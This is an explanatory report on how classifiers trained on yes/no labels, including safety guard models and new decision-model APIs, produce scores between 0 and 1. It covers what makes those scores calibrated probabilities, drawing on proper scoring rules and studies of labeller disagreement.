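# How classifiers trained on yes/no labels come to output graded risk scores, and whether those scores are well calibrated

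## What does a yes/no classifier put out?

A binary classifier is a computer program that sorts cases into two groups, such as spam and not spam, tumour and no tumour, or harmful and harmless. Its developers collect examples, label each one with the right answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), and adjust the program so that its output agrees more closely with the labels. Many classifiers return a number between 0 and 1 rather than a plain yes or no, and the people who run safety filters, medical screening tools and moderation systems tend to read that number as a risk. Since every label in the training data was a 0 or a 1, this report examines how the in-between numbers arise and how well they match actual outcomes.

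Suppose a chat service wants to filter out harmful messages. Staff mark many old messages as harmful or harmless, and engineers train a classifier on those labeled messages. When a user sends the new message "I'll kill you if you finished the milk," the classifier returns a score of 0.62.

### From a message to a score

The filter first has to turn the message into numbers. In the simplest design, logistic regression, the program adds up a weight for each word it finds. Say this filter starts every message at -1.6, adds 2.4 for "kill" and 0.5 for "you", and subtracts 0.8 for "milk". A message with all three words totals 0.5. This total is called the logit, and it has no upper or lower limit. A message full of threats might score 9, and a shopping list might score -7. A large neural network uses many layers of computation and millions or billions of weights instead of a word list, but its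 last step is also a weighted sum that produces one number.

The sigmoid then squeezes the logit z into a score s between 0 and 1:

s = 1/(1 + e^(-z))

For z = 0.5, e^(-0.5) is about 0.61, and 1/1.61 is 0.62. Some other values:

| Logit | Odds of yes to no | Score |
|---|---|---|
| -3 | 0.05 to 1 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 1.65 to 1 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 7.4 to 1 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 55 to 1 | 0.98 |

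Solving the sigmoid formula for the logit gives z = log(s/(1 - s)), so the logit is the natural logarithm of the odds that the score stands for. Adding 1 to the logit always multiplies the odds by about 2.7, but the effect on the score depends on the starting point. A step from 0 to 1 raises the score from 0.50 to 0.73, while a step from 3 to 4 raises it only from 0.95 to 0.98. No finite logit gives a score of exactly 0 or 1, so a filter that prints 1.00 has rounded the score.

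A score of 0.62 isn't a probability just because it lies between 0 and 1. The sigmoid turns any logit into a number in that range, even the logits of an untrained network with random weights. If the score means anything, it is because training adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty called cross-entropy, which favours some scores over others.

To decide what to do with the message, the service needs a threshold, the score above which it treats a message as a yes. The joke about the milk scores 0.62, so the filter blocks it at a threshold of 0.5, which corresponds to a logit of 0, and lets it through at 0.8. The operator can choose the threshold, but many never do. *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* (Husain and Saha, 2026) describes developers who leave it at the default of 0.50 without checking whether that works for their task.

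### Language models as yes/no classifiers

A language model can do the same job without anyone building a filter. Such a model reads a text and computes a logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a generalised sigmoid, the softmax, turns all those logits into probabilities that add up to 1. To get a classifier, a developer gives the model the message, asks whether it is harmful, and looks only at the tokens "yes" and "no". If their logits are a and b, the score is

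e^a/(e^a + e^b) = 1/(1 + e^(-(a - b)))

which is the sigmoid again, with the difference a - b as the logit. The division throws away everything the model put on other tokens. If "yes" has 3.1% of the total and "no" has 1.9%, with the remaining 95% on openings such as "This" or "I", the score is 3.1/5.0, or 0.62. A model that was about to write something else entirely still produces a score.

Tahir (2026), in *Build your own decision model*, tried the method on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with five lettered answers in place of yes and no. Asked the colour of the sky, the model gave blue a score of 0.9988. Asked whether a bat is most likely to be found in a cave, a baseball game, an attic, a zoo or a sporting goods store, it gave the cave 0.9978. The question is deliberately ambiguous, but the score barely reflects that. According to Tahir, without further training, such scores probably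 reflect the model's confidence in the next token rather than the chance that the answer is correct. On a set of commonsense questions, the model was also right much less often than its scores implied.

Developers of AI products use this kind of classifier, called a guard model, to monitor other AI systems. A guard model is a language model trained or prompted to classify a message or a chatbot's answer as safe or unsafe. It typically receives the text along with a description of what counts as unsafe, and software can compute a score from the tokens for "safe" and "unsafe" in the way just described.

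Since September 2026 several companies have also sold decision models: language models that return probabilities over fixed answers and no text. Almeida's *Introducing System One Models and Jev* (2026) announced the first, Jev, from the start-up TypeSafe AI, on 14 September. A developer sends Jev a text and one or more questions. Willison's *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM* (2026) explains that these can be choices among options, ratings on a scale, or yes/no questions. For a yes/no question, the developer writes a statement and gets back a number from 0 to 1 for how confident the model is that the statement is true. Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) records a real exchange about a customer whose payouts kept failing and who had contractors to pay by Friday. Jev returned 0.89 for whether the customer needed a reply that day and 0.07 for whether the customer was asking for a refund.

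OpenAI released a close counterpart, the Decisions API, on 6 October. (An API is an interface through which other programs call a model.) Willison (2026), in *llm-openai-decisions 0.1a0*, sent it a photograph of two pelicans and asked whether the photograph contained any mammals. The only field of interest in the reply was a probability of 0.0. OpenAI opened the service to all customers on 22 October, and *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) describes it as a tool for questions with bounded answers, built on the company's GPT-6 Luna model. Google released Gemini Decision on 11 November, which Choi and Yu (2026), in *Gemini Decisions API*, describe as offering "fast, calibrated multimodal decisions". Husain and Saha also list models from Perplexity, Liquid and Cloudflare.

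These products have put scores in front of many developers who have never trained a classifier, and their makers make fairly bold claims about the scores. Almeida promises "calibrated probabilities and confidence scores" with every answer. OpenAI's yes/no answer type estimates the probability that a condition is true, according to *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026), where an engineer at the monitoring company Datadog says the API helps score the risk of commands that AI agents write. "Risk" is a loose word for such a number, because people use it to mean at least three things.

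### Three ways to read 0.62

A moderator who sorts the day's messages by score and starts at the top uses a score of 0.62 only to place a message in the queue. For this purpose, all that matters is how well the scores rank harmful messages above harmless ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly picked harmful message scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one, which is 1 for a perfect filter and 0.5 for a filter that scores at random. The service can estimate it from the order of the scores on some messages of each label.

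Someone who reads the same number as "a 62% chance that this message is harmful" makes a much stronger claim, one about frequency. It holds if the filter is calibrated, meaning that among all cases with score s, the fraction with the label yes is s. Molas (2026), in *Jev can't be calibrated*, writes the condition as P(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p for every value of p that the classifier returns, where Y is the label and p̂ the score. If the chat service collects 200 messages that scored about 0.62, roughly 124 of them should carry the label harmful.

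A third reader takes 0.62 as a degree of harm and concludes that a message at 0.97 is worse than the one about the milk. Neither of the checks above tests this reading. The staff who labelled the old messages recorded only whether each was harmful, so a mild insult that all of them would mark as harmful can outscore a veiled threat that half of them would miss. To support this reading, someone would have to grade messages by how bad they are and compare the grades with the scores. The decision models Jev and the Decisions API each have a separate question type for degree, which rates a text against ordered levels such as calm, mildly annoyed, frustrated and angry.

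Ranking and calibration are easier to confuse, since both concern the yes/no label and a good classifier has both. Suppose the chat filter is calibrated, and an engineer divides every score by two. The 200 messages at 0.62 now sit at 0.31, and 124 of them are still harmful. The messages stay in the same order, so the ranking is as good as before, but the scores are no longer calibrated. No score now exceeds the old threshold of 0.5, so the filter blocks nothing. Moving the threshold to 0.25 restores the original decisions. Any change that preserves the order of the scores leaves the ranking the same, and a new threshold can restore the decisions, so a test of ranking alone can't be used to tell whether a score is a probability.

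Sellers sometimes blur the distinction. In a table that compares Jev with ordinary language models, Almeida glosses "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy". The halved scores would pass that test. (Elsewhere the same table speaks of honest probabilities, which is closer to the full condition.)

A classifier can also be calibrated without ranking messages at all. A population's base rate is its share of yes cases. If the base rate of harmful messages on the service is 3%, a program that returns 0.03 for every message without reading it is perfectly calibrated, because all messages get the same score and 3% of them are harmful. The service can use that score to predict about 3,000 harmful messages in the next 100,000 and hire moderators accordingly, but not to decide which messages to block. *What (and What Not) are Calibrated Probabilities Actually Useful for?* argues more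 generally that calibration supports estimating average losses but is not enough for deciding single cases. So the milk message could get 0.62 from one calibrated filter and 0.03 from another without contradiction, because each score describes the group of messages that share it.

All of these checks need held-out data, meaning labelled examples that the developers did not use in training. A network with enough weights can more or less memorise its training messages and return 0.99 for each harmful one and 0.01 for each harmless one. It would then score very well on both ranking and calibration for those messages, but the results would be a poor guide to how it handles new ones.

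The held-out messages also have to come from the place where the filter will run. Molas points out that two companies can define spam the same way and still receive different mail. A general-purpose model gives the same email the same score at both, but the emails that score 0.7 may be mostly spam at one company and mostly clumsy newsletters at the other. TypeSafe has never seen either company's mail, so Molas advises developers to treat Jev's outputs as scores and adjust them using their own labelled examples. Molas's argument shows that calibration on TypeSafe's data does not guarantee calibration on a customer's, which is a weaker claim than the post's title makes. Jev may still be close to calibrated for a particular company, and a few hundred labelled emails from that company's inbox would give a first indication.

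## Why does training on yes/no labels produce probabilities?

Cross-entropy assigns a loss to every training message. If staff marked a message harmful and the filter gives it the score p, the loss is -ln p, where ln is the natural logarithm. If they marked it harmless, the loss is -ln(1 - p). The joke about the milk, which scored 0.62, has a loss of 0.48 if its label is yes and 0.97 if its label is no. A confident mistake has a much larger loss, such as 4.61 for a harmful message that scores 0.01. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss over all the messages.

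### Ten messages, three yes labels

Suppose the training set contains ten messages that the filter can't tell apart, because they contain the same words from its list. Staff marked three of them harmful and seven harmless. The filter has to give all ten the same score p, so their average cost is

-0.3 ln p - 0.7 ln(1 - p)

It is tempting to think that the seven no labels outvote the three yes labels and that training drives the score towards 0. But at p = 0.01 the three harmful messages cost 4.61 each, and the average is 1.389. At p = 0.5 the average is only 0.693, and at p = 0.3 it is 0.611. Calculus shows that no score does better than 0.3. The slope of the average cost is

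-0.3/p + 0.7/(1 - p)

which is zero when 0.7p = 0.3(1 - p), so p = 0.3. The slope is negative below 0.3 and positive above it, so the cost has a single lowest point. None of the ten messages had the label 0.3. The number is the share of yes labels among messages that the filter treats alike, and the same algebra works for any other share.

Training software doesn't solve this equation. It starts from arbitrary weights and repeatedly moves the logit a little way in the direction that lowers the cost. To find the direction, it needs the rate at which the cost changes with the logit z. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 - p), and the cost of a harmful message changes with p at the rate -1/p. Multiplying the two gives p - 1. For a harmless message the product is 1/(1 - p) times p(1 - p), which is p. If y stands for the label, 1 or 0, both results fit one formula:

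p - y

Each step subtracts a multiple of this number from the logit, so a yes label pushes the logit up in proportion to 1 - p and a no label pushes it down in proportion to p. Suppose the ten messages start at a logit of 0, where the score is 0.5. The three yes labels push up by a total of 1.5 and the seven no labels push down by a total of 3.5, so the score falls. If each step moves the logit by the average push, the score drops to 0.45, then 0.41, and reaches 0.31 after ten steps. At a score of 0.3, each yes label pushes up by 0.7 and each no label pushes down by 0.3. Both sides total 2.1, so the score stops moving.

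Training a network with many layers also starts from p - y. The software works backwards from the last layer to find how much each weight contributed to this difference, and adjusts all the weights a little.

### Which penalties have this property

Cross-entropy belongs to a family of penalties called proper scoring rules. A penalty is proper if nobody can lower its expected value by stating a probability other than the true one, and strictly proper if every other statement makes the expected value worse. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, use rewards in place of penalties, which only flips the sign. They list both the logarithmic score, which is cross-entropy, and the squared difference between score and label as strictly proper. Other natural-looking penalties are not. For the ten messages, the averages are:

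| Penalty | Score 0.01 | Score 0.3 | Score 0.5 | Lowest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 1.389 | 0.611 | 0.693 | 0.3 |
| Squared error | 0.294 | 0.210 | 0.250 | 0.3 |
| Absolute error | 0.304 | 0.420 | 0.500 | 0 |
| Share of wrong decisions (threshold 0.5) | 0.300 | 0.300 | 0.300 | any score up to 0.5 |

For a group in which three messages in ten are harmful, absolute error, the distance between score and label, averages 0.3 + 0.4p. This average rises with p, so a filter that minimised it would give the group a score of 0 and report no risk. Gneiting and Raftery warn against a close relative of this penalty, the linear score for forecasts of continuous quantities, because it encourages forecasters to overstate the chances of the outcomes they think most likely.

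Accuracy has a different defect, because maximizing it need not lead to the true value of 0.3. A filter that answers no to all ten messages is wrong three times, whether it scores them 0, 0.01 or 0.49, and one that answers yes to all ten is wrong seven times. A score of 0.3 therefore does as well as any other score below the threshold but no better, so accuracy is proper but not strictly proper.

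Support vector machines, an older type of classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between yes and no cases, minimise the hinge loss, which discards the probability. The hinge loss is calculated directly from the logit, z. For a yes message, the loss is 1 - z when z is below 1 and zero otherwise. For a no message, it is 1 + z when z is above -1 and zero otherwise. The average loss for the ten messages is 1 + 0.4z between -1 and 1, and it is lowest at z = -1. The lowest point would still be -1 with one yes label in ten, or four. The output therefore shows which side of the boundary a group falls on but not its share of yes labels, so engineers who want probabilities have to add a separate correction afterwards.

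There are infinitely many strictly proper scoring rules, because any curve over the interval from 0 to 1 that bends upwards everywhere, like a hanging chain, produces one. A forecaster who states the probability p is assigned the line tangent to the curve at p. The score is the line's height at 1 if the event happens and its height at 0 if it doesn't. When the true probability is q, the expected score is the line's height at q. Every tangent lies below the curve except where it touches, so the forecaster gets the highest expected score by stating q. The curve p ln p + (1 - p) ln(1 - p) produces the negative of cross-entropy.

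### From weather forecasts to guard models

These rules come from attempts to grade people. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a grade for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau that forecasters could not improve by "hedging" or "playing the system". Brier wrote that a forecaster who put down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them would be "fooling nobody but himself". Brier's worked example also happens to have three yes cases (rain) in ten. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart got the best (lowest) grade, 0.42, by stating 0.3 every time. Stating 0.2 every time gave 0.44. The real forecasts, which varied from one occasion to the next, scored 0.19. Brier added up the squared errors for rain and for no rain, so these figures are double the squared error defined above.

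The statistician Leonard Savage studied the general mathematics of getting people to reveal their personal probabilities in a 1971 paper. Sono (2006), in *個人的確率の抽出に関する1971年のサヴェジ氏の論文の第10節について*, a Japanese commentary, quotes much of its last section, including a part headed "Yes, No, or Maybe is not enough". Savage had doctors, geologists and weather forecasters in mind, but he defined an expert broadly as "a mechanism, possibly with human components, generating numbers", which fits a neural network quite well. *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) credits McCarthy (1956) with the first general description of proper scoring rules, for a finite set of outcomes. Gneiting and Raftery (2007) extended it to outcomes of any kind. They also proposed fitting models by adjusting their parameters to get the best average score on the sample under a strictly proper rule. With yes/no labels and the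 logarithmic score, this is cross-entropy training.

Richard and Lippmann (1991), in *Neural Network Classifiers Estimate Bayesian a posteriori Probabilities*, complained that many users of neural networks expected outputs close to 0 or 1 and took a middling output as a sign that the network needed more training. They gave short proofs that both squared error and cross-entropy are lowest when each output equals the probability of the label given the input. For the ten messages, the average squared error is (p - 0.3)² + 0.21. The 0.21 comes from the variation in the labels and doesn't depend on p, so training can only reduce the first term, which is zero when p equals the true share of 0.3.

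Guard models still rely on this result. In *ForeSight*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2026) built a classifier that uses a chatbot's internal state just after its first token to predict whether its answer will be harmful. Three other language models judged each finished answer, and the researchers kept only the answers on which all three agreed, labeled 1 for harmful and 0 for harmless. They trained a small network with a sigmoid output and cross-entropy, and call the result a harmfulness probability. By the theorem, this is the probability that all three judges would call an answer harmful, given that they agree. Wang and colleagues report accuracy and F1 (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) at a threshold of 0.5, so their main results test the classifier's decisions but not its probabilities.

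The theorem also covers more than two outcomes, which matters for guard models that answer in words. *Shieldstral* (2026) describes a guard model trained on yes/no questions about a text, with cross-entropy over its whole vocabulary. The score uses only the "yes" and "no" logits, as in the previous section. Since the training answers were always one of those two words, a well-trained model should give almost no probability to other tokens, so ignoring them barely changes the score.

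### What logistic regression guarantees

Real messages are seldom interchangeable, so a model has to treat some different messages as similar. In logistic regression, the balance of pushes leads to an exact guarantee about the training data. The starting value (-1.6 in the milk example), called the intercept, is part of every message's logit, so the push on it is the sum of p - y over the whole training set. At the lowest cost that sum is zero. The scores then add up to the number of yes labels, and the mean score equals the share of yes labels. If staff marked 300 of 1,000 training messages harmful, the mean score is 0.3. The same reasoning applies to each word: among training messages that contain "kill", the mean score equals the share that staff marked harmful. (The guarantee for words fails if developers also penalise large weights, as many do.)

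Richard and Lippmann suggest checking any network by comparing its average output with the share of examples in the class. A large gap shows that the probabilities are off, but a match is only weak evidence that they are right. Suppose a filter uses only the number of threatening words in a message, and its training set has 100 messages with none, 100 with one and 100 with two.

| Threatening words | Share harmful | Score at the lowest cross-entropy |
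|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

The filter has a single weight for word count, so each extra word must add the same amount to the logit, and these are the best scores it can reach. The mean score and the share of harmful messages are both 0.5, as guaranteed. But of the 100 messages that score 0.5, staff marked 70 as harmful. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) make the general point in *Loss Minimization Yields Multicalibration for Large Neural Networks* that the logistic regression with the lowest expected loss need not be calibrated.

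With a weight of zero, this filter would be calibrated, because it would give every message 0.5, which matches the overall share. But its average cross-entropy would be 0.693, against 0.565 for the scores in the table. *On Calibration in Multi-Distribution Learning* (Verma, Fischer and Nalisnick, 2024) sets out the standard result that explains this. The expected value of a proper penalty is the sum of a calibration error and a refinement term, which is lower the better the scores separate yes cases from no cases. The scores in the table have a calibration error of 0.049 and a refinement term of 0.516, while the constant score has no calibration error and a refinement term of 0.693. Training minimises the total, so when the model can't achieve both calibration and better separation, training will leave some miscalibration if the gain in separation is larger. With separate weights for one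 word and for two, the filter could return 0.1, 0.7 and 0.7, and the calibration error would disappear.

### Conditions

According to the theorem, cross-entropy is lowest when the classifier outputs the true probability of a yes label for each message. A trained classifier can get close to that probability only if four conditions hold.

A classifier needs enough training data for its outputs to be close to the true probabilities. Training on the ten messages leads to an output of 0.3 because three of them had yes labels, but the share in a larger population could be different. Even if that share were exactly 0.3, a random sample of ten would contain exactly three yes labels only about 27% of the time. Richard and Lippmann tested the effect of sample size using artificial data for which they knew the true probabilities. Three kinds of network followed the true curve closely with 4,000 training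 samples per class and less closely with 1,000, and they were least accurate where there were few samples.

The model has to be flexible enough to represent the true probabilities, unlike the filter with one weight for the word count. In the same simulations, networks with 12 or 4 units in their middle layer did worse than networks with 24. Błasiok and colleagues show that calibration alone requires less. At all but a limited number of network sizes, a network with the lowest possible loss for its size is nearly calibrated on every group of cases that a smaller network of a given size could pick out. This holds even if the larger network can't represent the true probabilities. In their proof, if a group is badly calibrated, attaching the smaller network to the larger one can correct the group's scores and lower the loss. Since loss can't fall below zero, a slightly larger network can bring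 a big improvement at only a limited number of sizes.

Training has to succeed, since the theorem describes the lowest point of the loss and does not ensure that training reaches it. Richard and Lippmann had to choose the size of the training steps carefully, and small changes affected the accuracy of the probabilities. The result of Błasiok and colleagues also assumes a network already close to the lowest loss, and they say it doesn't apply to particular training methods such as stochastic gradient descent, the usual way of taking those steps.

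Finally, the classifier has to be used on cases that resemble the training data, both in the mix of messages and in how staff label them. Richard and Lippmann require that yes and no cases appear in training in their real proportions. Such data can be hard to collect because acting on a prediction can hide the outcome, a problem Savage noticed with experts. If a geologist advises against drilling and the company follows the advice, nobody learns whether there was oil. Similarly, a hospital that treats every patient with a high score doesn't find out what would have happened to those patients without treatment.

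## Where do the scores between 0 and 1 come from?

If staff marked three of ten similar messages harmful, training with cross-entropy pushes a filter to score them 0.3. But the filter may also give 0.3 to a message that any labeller would find easy to judge, or to one unlike anything in its training data. Scores between 0 and 1 have four main sources, and you can't tell from the score alone which one produced it.

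### Disagreement and missing facts

The most obvious source is disagreement among labellers. Suppose the training data contain the joke about the milk in a hundred slightly different wordings, and the service sent each one to a different member of staff. Sixty labelled it harmful and forty didn't. The filter does best by scoring every version 0.6. Longer excerpts or a better network wouldn't change that, because the staff disagree about the joke itself.

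Mixed labels can also arise when labellers agree completely, if they have information that the filter lacks. Staff who read the whole conversation can tell that "I know where you live" is harmless from a friend bringing soup and a threat from a stranger after a quarrel. If four in ten of these messages are threats, a filter that reads only single messages does best to score them all 0.4. Asking more staff wouldn't change that score, but giving the filter the whole conversation as input would, because it could then score some of the messages near 0 and the rest near 1. Many medical risk scores are intermediate for the same reason. A patient either has a heart attack within ten years or doesn't, but age and blood pressure aren't enough to determine which.

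By the theorem about proper scoring rules, the best score for both the joke and the ambiguous threat is the average label of all messages with the same input x, which *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (Fujisawa and Futami, 2025) writes as E[Y | x]. That average is 0.6 for the joke and 0.4 for the threat, so more data should bring the scores closer to those values, not to 0 or 1. No filter with the same input can avoid mistakes on these messages. At a threshold of 0.5, even the best filter disagrees with the label on four in ten messages of either kind.

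### Gaps and unfinished training

Suppose a filter only counts threatening words. Its training set has equal numbers of messages with 0, 1, 5 and 6 such words. Staff marked all the messages with 0 or 1 harmless and all those with 5 or 6 harmful, so messages with the same count always have the same label. If x is the number of threatening words, a filter with the logit 4(x - 2.5) gives a new message with three of them a score of 0.88, and a filter with the logit 4(x - 3.5) gives it 0.12. Both filters score every training message within 0.003 of its label, and they have the same cross-entropy on the training set.

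Because the sigmoid is smooth, the score has to pass through the middle values somewhere between one word and five, but the labels don't determine where. The training loss is a sum over messages in the training set, so it doesn't directly constrain the score of any other message. Scores in a gap are extrapolated, and they depend on the starting weights, the design of the network and when training ended. Gaps are harder to spot in a large network, which uses thousands of features instead of one word count.

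Developers sometimes deliberately leave borderline cases out of the training data. Wang and colleagues, for example, dropped the answers on which their three AI judges disagreed. Their classifier still gives such answers a score, but it interpolates that score from the clear yes and clear no cases it was trained on.

The fourth source is the model's failure to fit labels it does have. This can happen because the model is too simple, like the earlier filter with a single weight for word count, or because training stopped early. For example, if staff marked ten identical messages harmful, and training starts at a logit of 0 and moves it by the average push at each step, the score is 0.62 after one step, 0.76 after three and 0.91 after ten. Stopping after one step therefore gives these messages the same 0.62 as the milk joke, even though their labels are unanimous.

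Developers also restrain training on purpose to stop a model from memorising its examples. If they add a penalty of 0.05z² for large logits, the ten messages settle at 0.84 however long training lasts. Label smoothing, which might replace each label of 1 with 0.95 and each 0 with 0.05, makes them settle at 0.95. The theorem doesn't vouch for any of these numbers, since it describes the lowest point of plain cross-entropy with the real labels. (Large networks that train for a long time without much restraint tend to have the opposite problem, scores that are too extreme.)

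A mild penalty during training need not harm calibration much. For models trained with squared error and a penalty of strength λ, Fujisawa and Futami prove that a smoothed measure of calibration error on the training data is at most √(λ + e), where e is how far the training objective ends above its minimum. With λ = 0.01 and complete training, the limit is 0.1. The proof requires a family of models flexible enough to include every gentle correction of its own scores. One of the models they study meets this condition with a single input variable but not with several, and for several they give only a guarantee that improves more slowly with data.

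### A borderline case

The effect of disagreement is easiest to see in a case where the truth is known. Suppose every message has a true severity x from 0 to 10, and the service wants to block everything above 5. Labellers judge severity imperfectly, and some are stricter than others, so a labeller says yes when x plus some personal noise exceeds 5. If the noise follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve much like the normal one, with spread s, then the chance that it exceeds 5 - x is

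P(yes) = 1/(1 + e^(-(x - 5)/s))

This is the sigmoid with (x - 5)/s as the logit. A filter that could measure severity and had enough labels would learn this curve. The table gives its values for labellers who differ a good deal (s = 1) and labellers who agree closely (s = 0.25). The last column gives the values if five labellers with s = 1 vote on each message and the service keeps only the majority label.

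| True severity | One labeller, s = 1 | One labeller, s = 0.25 | Majority of five, s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.27 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 6 | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.9997 | 0.99 |

A message of severity 4 scores 0.27 with the first group of labellers (s = 1) and 0.02 with the second (s = 0.25). Scores between 0.1 and 0.9 cover severities from 2.8 to 7.2 when s = 1, but only from about 4.5 to 5.5 when s = 0.25. As s shrinks towards zero, the curve becomes a step from 0 to 1 at severity 5. The intermediate scores near the border therefore reflect disagreement among labellers. When labellers are consistent, or all apply one rule in the same way, the scores are almost binary.

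The score is the probability that this labelling process would produce a yes for a message like this one. The process includes the labellers, their instructions and how the service combines their answers. If the first group of staff drew the line at 6 instead of 5, the message of severity 4 would score 0.12. It would also score 0.12 if the line stayed at 5 and the service trained on the majority of five votes. That second 0.12 is the right forecast of the majority vote, but it is less than half the chance that the next labeller says yes.

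Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, analyse a very similar model, in which each labeller's reliability corresponds to 1/s and ranges from zero for someone who answers at random to infinity for someone who never errs. They show that logistic regression on all the individual labels recovers the right logits, while training on the majority of m labels keeps the scores in the same order but inflates the logits by a factor that grows roughly as the square root of m. (In the table, the majority of five turns a logit of -1 into about -2.) They tested this on 108 photographs of two similar blue bird species, with 39 labels each, and the model trained on all labels had fewer errors and better calibration. In their theory, however, if labellers don't follow the assumed curve, accuracy keeps improving with more votes per case under majority labels, but stops improving when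 a misspecified model uses all the labels.

A calibration check that uses majority labels will miss the inflation. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, built an artificial dataset in which labellers split 70 to 30 on one cluster of points, so that the cluster's majority label is always the same. A standard correction fitted to majority labels reduced the average gap between scores and majority labels from 3.25% to 1.11%, but increased the gap between scores and individual labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

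### How much safety labellers disagree

Real labellers of harmful content are often closer to the wide curve than the narrow one. *Calibrate, Don't Retrain* (Bisharat, Skees and colleagues, 2026) studied Instagram comments that five crowd workers had each rated as not cyberbullying, mild, moderate or severe. Of the 9,553 comments that counted as cyberbullying and had a clear most common severity, all five workers agreed on the severity of only 4.1%. This figure overstates disagreement about the yes/no question, because it measures agreement on degree and leaves out the many comments that most workers considered harmless. But the workers had a written rubric with examples, so vague instructions probably don't explain all of the disagreement.

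*Paved with True Intents* (2026) reports on borderline prompts sampled from the mistakes of a strong guard model. Several people labelled 225 prompts, with a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. When two people disagreed, they were usually one step apart on a four-point scale from safe to harmful. The noise model predicts roughly this pattern for borderline cases.

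Rater mistakes also add noise to the labels. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) analysed 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people each rated for safety. The task was to judge the chatbot's replies, but some raters marked a conversation unsafe because the user had said something harmful. Others disagreed about policy, such as whether a chatbot that changes the subject has done enough, and some differences in ratings were related to age or education. If 30% of raters call a reply unsafe, the 0.3 may reflect all of these causes, and cross-entropy doesn't distinguish between them. *DICES Dataset* (2023), which introduced the ratings, says that separating sincere beliefs from rater error needs more work.

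### When one rule or one judge makes the labels

A company with a content policy may not want to record its staff's personal opinions. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, tested how far instructions can reduce disagreement. They randomly split 60 people into three groups of 20, and every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

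| Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal view | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition was no better than asking for opinions. In terms of the curve, only the detailed guidelines made s much smaller.

AI judges can follow longer rules than people can remember. Berlin and Swanda (2026), in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, wrote a document for each category of harm, in one case over 300 lines long, and had people and language models apply it to 392 test conversations. When judging whether the user intended a non-violent crime, three people were not unanimous on 30.1% of conversations, compared with 8.4% for three models from different companies. For harassment, the rates were similar, at 4.3% for people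 and 3.8% for models. Some of the human disagreement arose because annotators assigned a conversation to a neighbouring category instead of answering the question they were asked.

If one AI judge with one rule labels every message, the true probability of a yes label is close to 0 or 1 almost everywhere, provided that the filter has the same information as the judge. A well-trained filter should then return few middling scores. A score of 0.62 mostly means that the filter hasn't learned how the judge would label the message, and it is weak evidence about whether people would disagree. Calibration is also measured against the judge's labels. If the judge wrongly flags medical questions about overdoses, a perfectly calibrated filter will score those questions near 1, and testing it on more labels from the same judge will not reveal the error.

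The labels can depend a great deal on the choice of judge. Oesterling and colleagues had five language models label answers about drugs and weapons as safe or unsafe, without detailed guidelines, and every pair of models gave different labels to 10% to 20% of the answers. *Protect* (2025) describes using a single AI teacher to relabel the training data for a set of guardrail models, which changed about 21% of the labels. Many of the changes removed false alarms, so the new labels may well be better, but the guardrail models' scores are now predictions of the teacher's labels.

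Even a middle category between safe and unsafe can come from models alone. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training one labelling model on extra safe examples and another on extra unsafe ones, then marking a text "Controversial" when the two models disagreed. The category contains texts whose label depends on the mix of training examples, and these are not necessarily the texts people disagree about.

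### Training on vote shares

Developers who want scores to reflect human disagreement can train on soft labels, which give the share of labellers who chose each answer. In an early large test, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019, *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*) collected 511,400 judgments on 10,000 tiny photographs of animals and vehicles, about 51 per image. They trained eight kinds of network on either the vote shares or the usual single labels. On new images of the same sort, training on vote shares raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% and cut cross-entropy from 0.7 to 0.5. It also made the networks much less confident when they were wrong. Most of the photographs are easy, though. Cheng and colleagues found that more than 80% had a unanimous label, and that their two methods differed little until they restricted the test to 441 harder images.

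Some of the gains from soft labels could come from correcting wrong labels, which collecting many votes also does. Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026), in *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, separated the two effects by having 480 people relabel images of digits. The most common answer differed from the original label for about 3% of handwritten digits. They compared training on the new majority labels with training on soft labels made from the same votes. Soft labels still improved accuracy a little, and improved calibration on difficult images more. For artificial digits that a model had blended and labelled itself, people disagreed with the model's label about a third of the time, so a model's own soft labels are a poor substitute for people's.

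Label smoothing is a cheaper substitute for training on vote shares, but it softens every label by the same amount, so it can't teach a model which cases people dispute. Kohli (2026), in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*, compared the two using 3,113 pairs of sentences, each with 100 votes on whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. The correlation between the model's uncertainty and the voters' disagreement was 0.49 after training on majority labels, between 0.45 and 0.49 with five strengths of smoothing, and 0.64 with vote shares.

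Three votes per item gave 81% of the improvement in matching the vote shares but only 51% of the improvement in that correlation. The correlation took about 20 votes per item to come close to its full value. In an exploratory run on safety ratings of chatbot conversations, three votes gave 90% and 62% of the improvements, respectively.

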